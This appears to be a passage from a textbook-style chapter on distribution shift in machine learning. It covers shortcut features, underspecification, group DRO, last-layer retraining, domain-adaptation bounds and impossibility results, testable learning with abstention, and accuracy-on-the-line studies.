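To measure the harm from a shortcut, researchers need images in which it fails. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa and Hashimoto, 2019) used the Waterbirds dataset, made by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. The smallest of the four combinations of bird and background, waterbirds on land, has only 56 images.

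An ordinary network scored about 97% on test images weighted to match the training mix, but only 60% on its worst group, a large loss from changing only the background. A network that used only the background would have misclassified every bird on the wrong background, so this one had also learned something about the birds themselves.

The 95% figure in Waterbirds was a design choice, so the experiment can't show how often backgrounds mislead networks in practice. A shortcut is also harmless where it still works. An app whose users photograph ducks on ponds, for example, would gain accuracy from recognising water. Whether an easy feature will fail therefore depends on the target domain and can't be determined from the training data.

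### Underspecification

Training can also fail to favor a reliable feature over an unreliable one. Suppose shape and background each predict the right label 90% of the time in training. A network that uses shape and a network that uses background would both score 90% on held-out photographs. In a domain where the background is uninformative, the network that uses shape would still score 90%, but the other would score 50%. As with the chest-drain detector, a larger test set from the original source would not reveal the difference.

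D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently in use. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the examples. Accuracy on the standard test averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Two networks with nearly the same accuracy on the standard test could therefore classify about 15% and 24% of the pixelated images correctly.

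This spread is small next to the average loss of 56 points. Choosing the best of the 50 networks would have recovered only a few of those points, because all of them did badly on pixelated images. The spread also depends on the kind of shift. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in unusual positions, the standard deviation was only 0.2 points. Underspecification is a good reason for a builder to test several trained copies under the conditions that matter, but it explains little of the loss that all the copies share.

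### Training for the worst group

If a builder knows the shortcut, one remedy is to change what training rewards. Instead of the average loss over all the examples, group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_w \max_g \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g} L\big(y_i, f(x_i,w)\big)$$

Here $g$ is a group and $n_g$ is the number of examples in it. In the cow example, following the background gives 100% accuracy on animals with their usual background and 0% on the rest. Following shape gives 85% in every group, so its worst-group accuracy is higher, but it lowers accuracy in the training domain from 95% to 85%.

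Sagawa and Hashimoto explain that the method can fail with large networks, because a network with enough parameters can fit every training example. It can memorise the 56 waterbirds on land. The training loss is then close to zero in every group, including the worst, so there is almost no loss left for the new objective to reduce. But the network still does badly on new images of waterbirds on land.

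Their solution was to make memorising harder, either with a stronger penalty on large parameters or by stopping training early. With the stronger penalty, group DRO reached about 85% on the worst group in Waterbirds. Ordinary training with the same penalty reached only 21%, since a network that can't memorise the exceptions relies even more on the background. CelebA is a set of celebrity photographs labelled by hair colour, in which blond men are rare. Both kinds of training scored about 41% on its worst group with the usual settings, and group DRO rose to about 87% with the stronger penalty. Across two image tasks and one language task, the gains were 10 to 40 points.

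The special objective may matter less than the group labels it uses. In *Simple Data Balancing Achieves Competitive Worst-Group-Accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) found that ordinary training on equal numbers of examples from each group did about as well. Both approaches require someone to know the shortcut and record it for at least some of the images. Correcting one shortcut can also make a network rely more on another. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) found that many existing methods had this effect on images of cars with two shortcuts, the background and a nearby object.

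### Retraining only the last layer

A cheaper remedy leaves most of the network alone. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, first trained a network on Waterbirds in the ordinary way. They then froze everything except the final layer and refitted that layer on a small held-out set with equal numbers from each group. Accuracy on the worst group rose from about 75% to 93%, while average accuracy fell from 98% to 94%. (Their ordinary network was already better than Sagawa and Hashimoto's, so the starting points differ.)

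The final layer uses only the representation, so the earlier layers must already have extracted enough information to recognise the birds. This is strong evidence that a network can rely on a shortcut and still have learned other features. In the cow example, retraining the last layer would reduce the background's weight from 2.94 to zero and keep the weight on shape. Retraining the last layer of large ImageNet networks also reduced their reliance on backgrounds and texture.

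How the reliable feature got into the representation is less clear. The Waterbirds networks started from parameters pretrained on ImageNet, which contains dozens of bird species, so they may have already learned many features of birds before training on images with pasted backgrounds. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) reports that ordinary training produced representations about as good as those from methods designed to resist shortcuts, but that the choice of architecture and pretraining made a large difference.

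Retraining fails when the representation lacks the reliable feature, as seemed to happen with the unfamiliar gearbox in the vibration tests. It also fails when there are no suitable images to retrain on. Mount Sinai and NIH both had patients with and without pneumonia, so researchers could draw a balanced set from the two. They could not draw one from a collection in which every collapsed lung appears with a chest drain.

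## What can be guaranteed on a new domain

Retraining the last layer needs labelled images in which the shortcut fails, but Hospital B may have only unlabelled X-rays. It would still like a proven limit on how often A's pneumonia classifier will be wrong before using it. Such limits exist, but they all include a quantity that the hospital can't determine from unlabelled data.

### An upper limit on target error

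The best-known limit comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It applies to questions with two possible answers. Let $H$ be the set of classifiers that the training procedure could produce, and let $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ be the error rates of a classifier $h$ on the source and target domains. Then for every $h$ in $H$,

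$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{H\Delta H}(S,T) + \lambda$$

The middle term measures the divergence between the two domains. Take any two classifiers $h$ and $h'$ from $H$ and compare how often they disagree on source inputs with how often they disagree on target inputs. Half the divergence is the largest gap that any pair produces:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{H\Delta H}(S,T) = \sup_{h,h'\in H}\Big|\Pr_S[h(x)\ne h'(x)] - \Pr_T[h(x)\ne h'(x)]\Big|$$

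The last term, $\lambda$, is the smallest value of $\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T$ that a single classifier in $H$ can achieve. Call that classifier $h^*$.

Suppose A's classifier $h$ is wrong on 5% of A's images, half the divergence is 20 points, and $h^*$ is wrong on 1% of images at A and 2% at B, so $\lambda$ is 3%. The bound is then $5 + 20 + 3 = 28\%$. The proof takes three steps:

1. Whenever $h$ and $h^*$ disagree on an image, one of them is wrong. They therefore disagree on at most $5 + 1 = 6\%$ of A's images.
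2. Moving from A to B changes their rate of disagreement by at most 20 points, so they disagree on at most 26% of B's images.
3. Whenever $h$ is wrong on one of B's images, either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two disagree. So $h$ is wrong on at most $26 + 2 = 28\%$ of B's images.

Steps 1 and 3 are the triangle inequality applied to error rates. Writing $\varepsilon(h,h^*)$ for the rate of disagreement, the whole argument is

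$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_T(h^*) + \varepsilon_T(h,h^*) \le \varepsilon_T(h^*) + \varepsilon_S(h,h^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}d_{H\Delta H} \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}d_{H\Delta H} + \lambda$$

The 28% is a ceiling, not a forecast. The classifier could do just as well at B as at A.

### What the hospitals can estimate

Hospital A can estimate the source error from held-out images. The two hospitals can estimate the divergence from unlabelled images by training a classifier to tell A's images from B's. If the best such classifier is wrong on a share $e_A$ of A's images and a share $e_B$ of B's, half the divergence is $1 - (e_A + e_B)$. The 20 points in the example correspond to a classifier that is wrong on 40% of each hospital's images.

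Finding the best domain classifier is computationally intractable for most useful choices of $H$, so researchers train one with ordinary methods, which may miss the best one. If so, they have underestimated the divergence, and 28% is no longer a guaranteed upper bound. The divergence also depends on $H$. In *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020) show two overlapping samples that a nonlinear classifier can separate but a linear one can't, so the same data have a larger divergence when $H$ is richer.

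Nobody can estimate $\lambda$ without target labels, because it depends partly on concept shift, which unlabelled data can't reveal. Suppose the two hospitals' X-rays follow the same distribution but their radiologists would label 10% of them differently. On each disputed image, any classifier is wrong at one hospital or the other, so $\lambda$ is at least 10%.

### Inputs that the source never shows

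The simplest impossibility result concerns target inputs that never occur in the source. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives a short proof. Let $M$ be a set of inputs with probability zero in the source and positive probability in the target. Suppose two versions of the target have the same inputs and the same labels outside $M$, but opposite labels on $M$. The training data and any unlabelled target data are identical in both versions, so a learning algorithm cannot distinguish them.

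If 30% of B's X-rays are of children and A never treats children, then the classifier gets each child's X-ray wrong in at least one of the two versions. Its error rates on B in the two versions therefore add up to at least 30%, so in at least one version it is wrong on at least 15% of B's images. Neither more data from A nor a better algorithm would change this.

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows that covariate shift, the assumption that the same input always has the same answer, is very weak on its own. In one of the paper's examples, the inputs are evenly spaced points on a line. The odd-numbered points belong to the source and all have the answer "no", while the even-numbered points belong to the target and all have the answer "yes". Covariate shift holds because no point has two different answers. The divergence is tiny because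 classifiers that cut the line at a threshold can barely distinguish the two domains. Yet a threshold that is right throughout the source is wrong on nearly the whole target.

They prove that covariate shift does not guarantee success when combined with only a small divergence or only a small $\lambda$. By the bound above, a small divergence and a small $\lambda$ together are enough, even without covariate shift. This is consistent with the pedestrian example, where importance weights worked because day images looked alike in both domains and so did night images. Real photographs almost never repeat exactly, so covariate shift, which only concerns identical inputs, helps little without a further assumption about similar ones.

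### When reweighting makes things worse

The same paper shows that reweighting source data to resemble the target can increase error. In a version of its example with round numbers, source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The correct source label is "no" between 0.7 and 0.9 and "yes" elsewhere. All target inputs lie between 0.9 and 1. The available classifiers output "yes" below a threshold and "no" above it.

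Ordinary training puts the threshold at 0.7, which is wrong only on the top 10% of source inputs. The classifier therefore labels every target input "no". Reweighting counts only the source inputs between 0.9 and 1, whose label is "yes", so the threshold moves to 1 and the classifier labels every target input "yes". With the same available data, reweighting cuts the target error from 100% to zero if the true target labels are all "yes", but raises it from zero to 100% if they are all "no".

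In the second case, inputs between 0.9 and 1 have different answers in the two domains, which violates covariate shift. Interleaving the source and target points, as in the odd-and-even example, removes the violation but does not help the learner. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, describes the danger in terms of the bound, where reweighting reduces the divergence but can raise $\lambda$, which nobody can observe. Here reweighting raises $\lambda$ from 10% to 100%.

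### Perfectly aligned domains with opposite answers

Many adaptation methods try to reduce the divergence by learning a representation in which source and target inputs look alike. In *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) constructed a case where the source and target representations match exactly but the classifier mislabels every target input.

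Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the answer is "yes" above −0.5. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the answer is "yes" below 1.5. A classifier that answers "yes" between −0.5 and 1.5 is right everywhere, so $\lambda$ is zero. Now let the representation add 1 to every source input and subtract 1 from every target input:

| Domain | Input | Right answer | Representation |
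|---|---:|---|---:|
| Source | −0.75 | No | 0.25 |
| Source | −0.25 | Yes | 0.75 |
| Target | 1.25 | Yes | 0.25 |
| Target | 1.75 | No | 0.75 |

Both domains now fill the range from 0 to 1 evenly, so the divergence is zero. But every point in that range has opposite answers in the two domains, so a classifier with no source error is wrong on every target input. The bound still holds because the change of representation has raised $\lambda$ from zero to 100%.

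A representation that replaces each target input $x$ with $2 - x$ would have worked. It also spreads the target evenly from 0 to 1, and it puts the "yes" answers on the same side as in the source. The two representations have the same source error and the same divergence, so without target labels or other knowledge of the domains, there is no reason to prefer the one that works.

Alignment also causes errors when the correct answers have different frequencies in the two domains. If the representations have the same distribution at both hospitals, any classifier that uses only the representation will report pneumonia equally often at both. Suppose 50% of A's patients have pneumonia and 5% of B's do. A classifier that reports it for 50% of patients is wrong for at least 45% of B's. Lowering that rate toward 5% reduces the minimum error at B but raises it at A by the same amount, so the two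 hospitals' error rates always add up to at least 45 percentage points.

Zhao and colleagues prove a more general limit that also covers imperfect alignment:

$$\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\big(d_{JS}(Y_S, Y_T) - d_{JS}(Z_S, Z_T)\big)^2$$

Here $Y$ is the answer, $Z$ is the representation, and $d_{JS}$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The limit applies when the distribution of answers differs between the domains at least as much as the distribution of representations does. For the two hospitals with perfect alignment, the limit is about 10%, while the direct count gives 45%. In the one-dimensional example, the limit is zero because "yes" is equally common in both domains, although the true total is 100%.

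They also trained an alignment method to recognise digits across three datasets with different digit frequencies. Target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations, then gradually declined while source accuracy kept rising. This fits the theory, but the decline alone doesn't show that the differing digit frequencies caused it.

### Are the bounds too loose to matter?

For deep networks, the bound's numerical values are often useless. Zech and colleagues' network for recognising the hospital was almost never wrong. If networks of that kind do the diagnosis, half the divergence between Mount Sinai and NIH is at least 99.9 points, so the bound permits almost any error rate. The divergence counts every difference that a network could detect, including ones unrelated to pneumonia.

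Estimating the divergence from a finite sample makes matters worse. With $m$ unlabelled inputs from each domain, the full theorem of Ben-David and colleagues adds

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2v\log(2m)+\log(2/\delta)}{m}}$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted chance that the bound fails, and $v$ is the VC dimension of $H$, the largest number of inputs that classifiers in $H$ can label in every possible way. With $v = 10$, 100,000 images from each hospital and $\delta = 5\%$, this adds 20 points. With $v$ and $m$ both equal to a million, it adds more than 2,000 points, in a bound on a quantity that can't exceed 100.

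A hospital that can label a few hundred of its own images should measure the model's error rate directly. With 400 randomly chosen images, two standard deviations of the estimate are at most five percentage points.

The objection is weaker against the impossibility results, because they apply to every learning algorithm, whatever the size of its network, and don't rely on a loose inequality. Low source error and well-aligned representations therefore don't show that a model will work on the target. The developer also needs a reason to believe that source and target images with similar representations have the same labels, such as knowledge of how the images and labels were produced.

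Stavropoulos tightens the older bound by removing its separate source-error term. If the best classifier in $H$ is wrong on 4% of the source and the target is identical to the source, $\lambda$ is 8%, and the bound on target error falls from 12% to 8%. His method looks for a classifier $h$ that disagrees with each $f$ in $H$ on the target no more often than $f$ is wrong on the source, apart from a small margin. Taking $f = h^*$ in this condition shows that the target error of $h$ is at most $\varepsilon_S(h^*) + \varepsilon_T(h^*) = \lambda$ plus the margin. The learner can check the condition without target labels, but $\lambda$ remains unknown.

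### Learners that may refuse

A newer approach allows the learner to decline. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, define a learner that receives labelled source data and unlabelled target data, then either refuses the target or accepts it and returns a classifier. The learner must meet two conditions with high probability:

- **Soundness:** if it accepts, the classifier's target error is at most a chosen $\varepsilon$.
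- **Completeness:** if the source and target inputs have the same distribution, it accepts.

The second condition rules out a learner that avoids mistakes by always refusing. Neither condition assumes anything about the target inputs, but the soundness condition assumes that one rule in $H$ gives the right answer throughout both domains. Without that assumption, the guarantee weakens to a multiple of $\lambda$ plus $\varepsilon$, and provably no learner can avoid the dependence on $\lambda$. If B's X-rays have the same distribution as A's but B's radiologists reverse every label, the learner has to accept.

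One of their algorithms computes the average of each input variable and of each product of up to $k$ variables, and gives no answer if any average differs noticeably between the domains. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the labelled source data and uses its sign as the answer. This works if the true rule lies between two polynomials that are close together on the source. When the averages match, the two polynomials must also be close together on the target, which limits how differently the rule can behave there. With $k = 4$, there are about 4.6 million averages to compare for 100 variables, and more than $10^{17}$ for an X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels.

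The algorithms also need assumptions about the source. The 2023 results cover simple rules, such as decision trees and halfspaces, with source inputs that follow a Gaussian distribution or consist of random bits. (A halfspace adds up weighted inputs and outputs "yes" if the sum is above a threshold, much as a network's final layer does.) Pixels in X-rays follow neither distribution, so these guarantees don't cover hospital A's classifier.

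Some assumption of this kind seems unavoidable. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, show that an efficient learner for halfspaces that worked with every source distribution would also solve a learning problem widely believed to be intractable. They avoid this obstacle for halfspaces by letting the learner request labels for inputs of its choice before it sees the target. Even with Gaussian inputs, high accuracy requires long running times. When no halfspace fits the data perfectly, the known algorithms take time of roughly $D^{1/\varepsilon^2}$ for $D$ variables, and Stavropoulos proves that a broad family of methods needs at least about $D^{1/\varepsilon}$.

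The original definition also allows a learner to refuse a whole hospital because of a small difference, which would be impractical. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) develops learners that must accept the target data when the source and target distributions are moderately close. A learner can also refuse individual inputs. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) gives faster algorithms for this, again under assumptions about the source distribution. The learner first fits a classifier, then repeatedly looks for regions that contain far more of the target than of the source, and refuses inputs from them.

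If the learner may refuse at most a share $\eta$ of source inputs, the share of target inputs that it accepts and gets wrong is at most

$$\varepsilon_T(h^*) + \frac{\varepsilon_S(h^*) + \min_{f\in H}\varepsilon_S(f)}{\eta} + \varepsilon$$

With the earlier figures of 2% and 1% for $h^*$, and a best possible source error of 1%, this is 22% plus $\varepsilon$ when $\eta$ is 10%, and 12% plus $\varepsilon$ when $\eta$ is 20%. Small source errors therefore make the guaranteed error large unless the learner is allowed to refuse often.

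The formula limits refusals only in the source. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) explains that no fixed limit is possible in the target, because sometimes most of the target is unfamiliar and the learner should refuse most of it. The thesis also warns that uneven refusals can themselves be harmful. If A never treated children, a learner that refused every child's X-ray at B would make no mistakes on them, but B's children would get no benefit from the classifier.

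## Does accuracy on familiar data predict accuracy on new data?

The guarantees for new domains allow almost any error rate for a deep network, but measured error rates are often much more regular. When Recht and colleagues rebuilt the ImageNet test set, for example, every classifier lost accuracy but the ranking barely changed. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested how widely this regularity holds. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and measured each model's accuracy on held-out data from the source domain (in-distribution accuracy) and on data from a different distribution (out-of-distribution accuracy). On many pairs of datasets, in-distribution accuracy predicted out-of-distribution accuracy almost exactly.

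### A line through hundreds of models

The pattern is clearest after a probit transform, which replaces an accuracy $p$ with $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability $p$. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. The transform stretches the scale near 100%, so that going from 98% to 99% counts for about eleven times as much as going from 50% to 51%. On this scale the models lie close to a straight line:

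$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{out}}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{in}}) + b$$

The last column below gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in transformed out-of-distribution accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Source data | New data | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | Recht and colleagues' new test set | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| ImageNet | Recht and colleagues' new test set | 219 | 0.996 |
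| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | Cameras in other places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models without pretraining | Cameras in other places | 63 | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10, changing a network's size, training it for longer or giving it more data from the same source changed its accuracy on both familiar and new data, but the linear relationship between the two accuracies stayed the same.

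### Effective robustness

A high $R^2$ doesn't mean models keep their accuracy. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reports a slope of 0.842 and an intercept of −0.216 for the new CIFAR-10 test set. A model with 90% accuracy on the original has a transformed score of 1.28, so the line predicts $0.842 \times 1.28 - 0.216 = 0.86$ on the new set, which is an accuracy of 80.6%. The line predicts lower accuracy on the new set for every model that scores above about 9% on the original. Guessing among the ten classes gives 10%, so every model on the line that is better than chance loses accuracy.

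Effective robustness is a model's out-of-distribution accuracy minus the accuracy that the line predicts for it:

$$\text{effective robustness} = \text{acc}_{\text{out}} - \Phi\big(a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{in}}) + b\big)$$

Three imaginary models show how it differs from accuracy.

| Model | Original set | New set | Line predicts | Effective robustness |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A, on the line | 95.0% | 87.9% | 87.9% | 0 |
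| B, above the line | 90.0% | 85.0% | 80.6% | 4.4 points |
| A, but guessing on 6% of images | 90.0% | 83.3% | 80.6% | 2.7 points |

Model B loses five points where the line predicts a loss of more than nine, so something other than its accuracy on familiar images helps it on new ones. Model A is still the better choice for both test sets. The last row adapts an example from Miller and colleagues, who point out that random guessing can move a model above the line while lowering its accuracy on both test sets. They therefore ask researchers to report both accuracies as well as the distance from the line.

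### Why a line might appear

Miller and colleagues also offer a simplified theory. Suppose there are two equally common classes, each a round Gaussian cloud of points with standard deviation $\sigma$, centred on $\mu$ and $-\mu$. A classifier that adds up the inputs with weights $\theta$ and reports the sign has a transformed accuracy of $\theta\cdot\mu/(\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert)$. In the new domain, the centre moves to $\alpha\mu + \beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction, and the standard deviation becomes $\gamma\sigma$. Then

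$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{out}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{in}}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\,\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

With many input variables, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed set of weights. The last term is then close to zero for every classifier, so the classifiers fall near a line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. If the shift instead changes a feature that only some classifiers rely on, the last term differs between classifiers and they no longer fall near a single line.

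Under some real shifts, accuracy on familiar data is a poor predictor of accuracy on new data. In Camelyon17, the task is to detect tumour cells in tissue images from several hospitals. Models that scored 95% at the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at a new one. Adding random pixel noise to CIFAR-10 images also gave a poor fit between accuracy on the original images and accuracy on the noisy ones, with an $R^2$ of 0.44. When the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the images themselves, $R^2$ rose to 0.93, as expected from the theory.

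### From the line to a claim about shortcuts

Many researchers have gone further and concluded from these lines that harmful shortcut features are rare and that better ordinary training is enough. They argue that if such shortcuts were common, models could gain accuracy in the source domain by relying on them but would lose accuracy elsewhere, so the most accurate models in the source domain would often be the least accurate in other domains, whereas benchmarks usually show the opposite.

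*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared algorithms on seven datasets, each with several domains, and found that carefully implemented empirical risk minimisation did as well as the best specialised methods. Miller and colleagues nevertheless say researchers should not work only on in-distribution accuracy, partly because under some shifts it has no linear relationship with accuracy on the new data.

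A shortcut that all the models share lowers the whole line, so even a perfect line wouldn't show that shortcuts are harmless. Suppose every model classifies a fifth of the cow and camel photographs by background, which always gives the right answer in the source and the wrong one in the target, and classifies the rest by shape. A model that is right on 75% of the rest scores 80% in the source and 60% in the target. A model that is right on 90% of the rest scores 92% and 72%. The model that does better in the source also does better in the target, but both lose 20 points there because of the shortcut.

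### Models that previous studies left out

The choice of models to compare can also hide a trend in which accuracy on new data falls as in-distribution accuracy rises. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, took ten networks that the Camelyon17 benchmark's creators had trained from different random seeds. They retrained only the last layer of each network for one to ten passes through the data, using ten new seeds per network, which gave 1,000 models. For nearly every network, models with higher in-distribution accuracy tended to have lower accuracy at the new hospital. In-distribution accuracy varied little, so the pattern was sometimes hard to see.

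To cover a wider range, Teney and colleagues trained another 24,000 last layers with a penalty that pushes models to rely on different features. Among these, scores at the target hospitals first rose with scores at the source hospitals, then clearly fell, as if training first helped at both sets of hospitals and then improved the fit to the source while hurting performance at the target. When the researchers kept only the ordinary models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the falling trend disappeared. The points formed a vertical strip, with similar scores at the source hospitals and a wide range at the target hospitals, much like a result in an earlier large study.

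Teney and colleagues also found inverse relations on four of five further datasets, without using the special penalty. One involves sorting scientific abstracts from a later period into 172 categories. Another is Waterbirds, where the out-of-distribution score was accuracy on the group where the model did worst, so a conflict with average accuracy is less surprising. They say they can't estimate how common such cases are. The conflict isn't inevitable, since methods that use extra knowledge of the task beat their best models on both Camelyon17 scores. But a builder who uses only in-distribution accuracy to decide when to stop training could discard the model that would have worked best at the new hospital.

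### Memorised labelling errors

Wrong labels in the training data can turn a positive correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data into a negative one. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained about 400 models on satellite images, 90% of which followed a fixed pairing of region and label. They also corrupted training labels with a probability of 0.5, then tested the models on images from a later period.

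| Training labels | Did models fit every training label? | Relation between the two accuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Yes | Rising |
| Corrupted | Yes | Falling |
| Corrupted | No | Rising, but weaker |

When labels were corrupted but region and label were not linked, the correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data was close to zero. The negative correlation therefore required both a shortcut and memorised label errors. Experiments with coloured digits gave a similar result, with a positive correlation at low noise and a negative one at high noise.

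They argue that the reliable features can't account for a wrong label, so a model that fits it must put weight on nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task. Many small weights on these features can do little harm on the source data but a lot on other data. Suppose the reliable feature adds 2 to a model's score for the right answer, and 100 nuisance features each have a weight of 0.1. If the nuisance features average zero in the source data and vary independently with a variance of 0.1, together they typically change the score by only about 0.3. If each one shifts by 0.25 in new data in the direction that reduces the score, together they lower it by 2.5, and the model gets the answer wrong.

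In a simulation with one reliable feature, 299 nuisance features and 20% wrong labels, more training data raised in-distribution accuracy but lowered out-of-distribution accuracy, because it gave the model more wrong labels to memorise. However, Sanyal and colleagues constructed each shift to work against the weights of the model they were testing. When the shift was nearly perpendicular to the weights, out-of-distribution accuracy again rose with in-distribution accuracy, as in Miller and colleagues' theory. The satellite test is better evidence of what can happen naturally, because its shift came from the passage of time, but few datasets have so many wrong labels.

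### Averages that hide a falling trend

A benchmark can also show a linear relationship between models' accuracy on familiar data and their accuracy on new data because it never tests the relevant shortcuts. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive conditions under which a shift in the data reveals a model's reliance on shortcuts, and show that the linear relationship disappears under those conditions. Most of the leading benchmarks they checked still showed the relationship. Such benchmarks are poor evidence that shortcuts are harmless, though this doesn't establish how often harmful shifts occur in use.

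Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched existing benchmarks for groups of out-of-distribution images on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse. They trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which out-of-distribution images each one classified correctly. Their method, OODSelect, gives each image a weight between 0 and 1, then adjusts the weights step by step to minimize the correlation between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on the selected images. A penalty keeps the selection near a chosen size. The correlation ranges from 1, when the models' two accuracies lie exactly on a rising line, to −1, when they lie exactly on a falling line.

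One dataset, Terra Incognita, contains photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. The models learned from cameras at three locations and were tested at a fourth. Across all images from the fourth location, the correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data was 0.89. For 1,000 selected images, about 16% of that set, it was −0.77. The selected images included partly hidden bobcats and infrared photographs, while those left out tended to resemble the training data, such as daylight pictures with a bobcat in the centre.

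For chest X-rays, the models were trained on four public collections to distinguish images with an abnormal finding from those without one. On a fifth collection, the correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data was 0.86, but on 55,000 selected images, about 77% of that collection, it was −0.60. Accuracy can fall on most of the images and still rise overall. For example, if a model that does better on familiar data is one point less accurate on 77% of the new images and ten points more accurate on the other 23%, its overall accuracy on them is about 1.5 points higher. A correlation of −0.60 doesn't necessarily mean a large loss, because it measures how consistently accuracy falls rather than how far.

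Other datasets gave weaker results. In PACS, where the models had to recognise objects in sketches after training on photographs, paintings and cartoons, the largest selection with a correlation of −0.3 or lower contained only 6% of the images. Salaudeen and colleagues write in one version of their abstract that the positive correlation is "often" an artefact of averaging, and in the version on the NeurIPS website that it "can be" one. The second wording fits their results better.

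### Is the selection circular?

Anyone who searches thousands of images for a falling trend is likely to find one, even if the models' errors are random. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore used one group of models to select the images and a separate group to calculate the reported correlation. Random errors in the first group wouldn't recur in the second, so a trend that persists must come from errors that the models share. The strength of the correlation changed when the two groups came from different architecture families, but the conclusion held. It also held for rank correlation, which a few unusual models can't easily distort.

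The correlation stayed strongly positive on randomly selected images, so smaller test sets alone don't cause the reversal. It was near zero on the images that most models got wrong, so difficulty alone doesn't cause it either.

These checks make a chance result unlikely, but they don't prove that shortcuts are responsible. All the models were tested on the same images, and the method has no rule for recognising such images in a new collection. Differences in labelling could also produce a falling trend. If the fifth hospital system marks certain borderline X-rays as normal and the others mark them as abnormal, models that learn the source labels better will score worse on those X-rays. The category "pleural other" applied to 68% of the selected X-rays, compared with 61% overall. This suggests that the selection isn't arbitrary, but it doesn't identify the feature that misled the models.

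Some researchers would reply that a feature isn't a harmful shortcut if it helps on average in the new domain. That is reasonable for a user who cares only about average accuracy. Salaudeen and colleagues object that the average can hide harm to particular groups. A hospital, for example, would want to know if a model with a better overall score was worse for some of its patients.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

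A line is useful for prediction only if someone knows its slope and intercept, which normally requires labels from the new domain. Baek and colleagues found a way to estimate them without labels. The agreement between two models is the share of inputs on which they give the same answer. When neural networks' accuracies fall on a line, the agreements between pairs of networks usually fall on nearly the same line. The simplest version of the method has three steps:

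1. Measure the agreement of every pair of networks on source data and on unlabelled target data.
2. Fit a line to these agreements after the probit transform.
3. Use its slope and intercept to convert each network's source accuracy into an estimate of its target accuracy.

For the new CIFAR-10 test set, the agreement line has a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. For a network with 90% source accuracy, it predicts 81.4% accuracy on the new set, while the accuracy line predicts 80.6%. A refined version that also uses each network's agreement with the others had an average error of 1.1 percentage points on this test set and 1.3 on satellite images. The errors were about five points on Camelyon17 and a set of wildlife photographs, where neither accuracy nor agreement followed a clear line.

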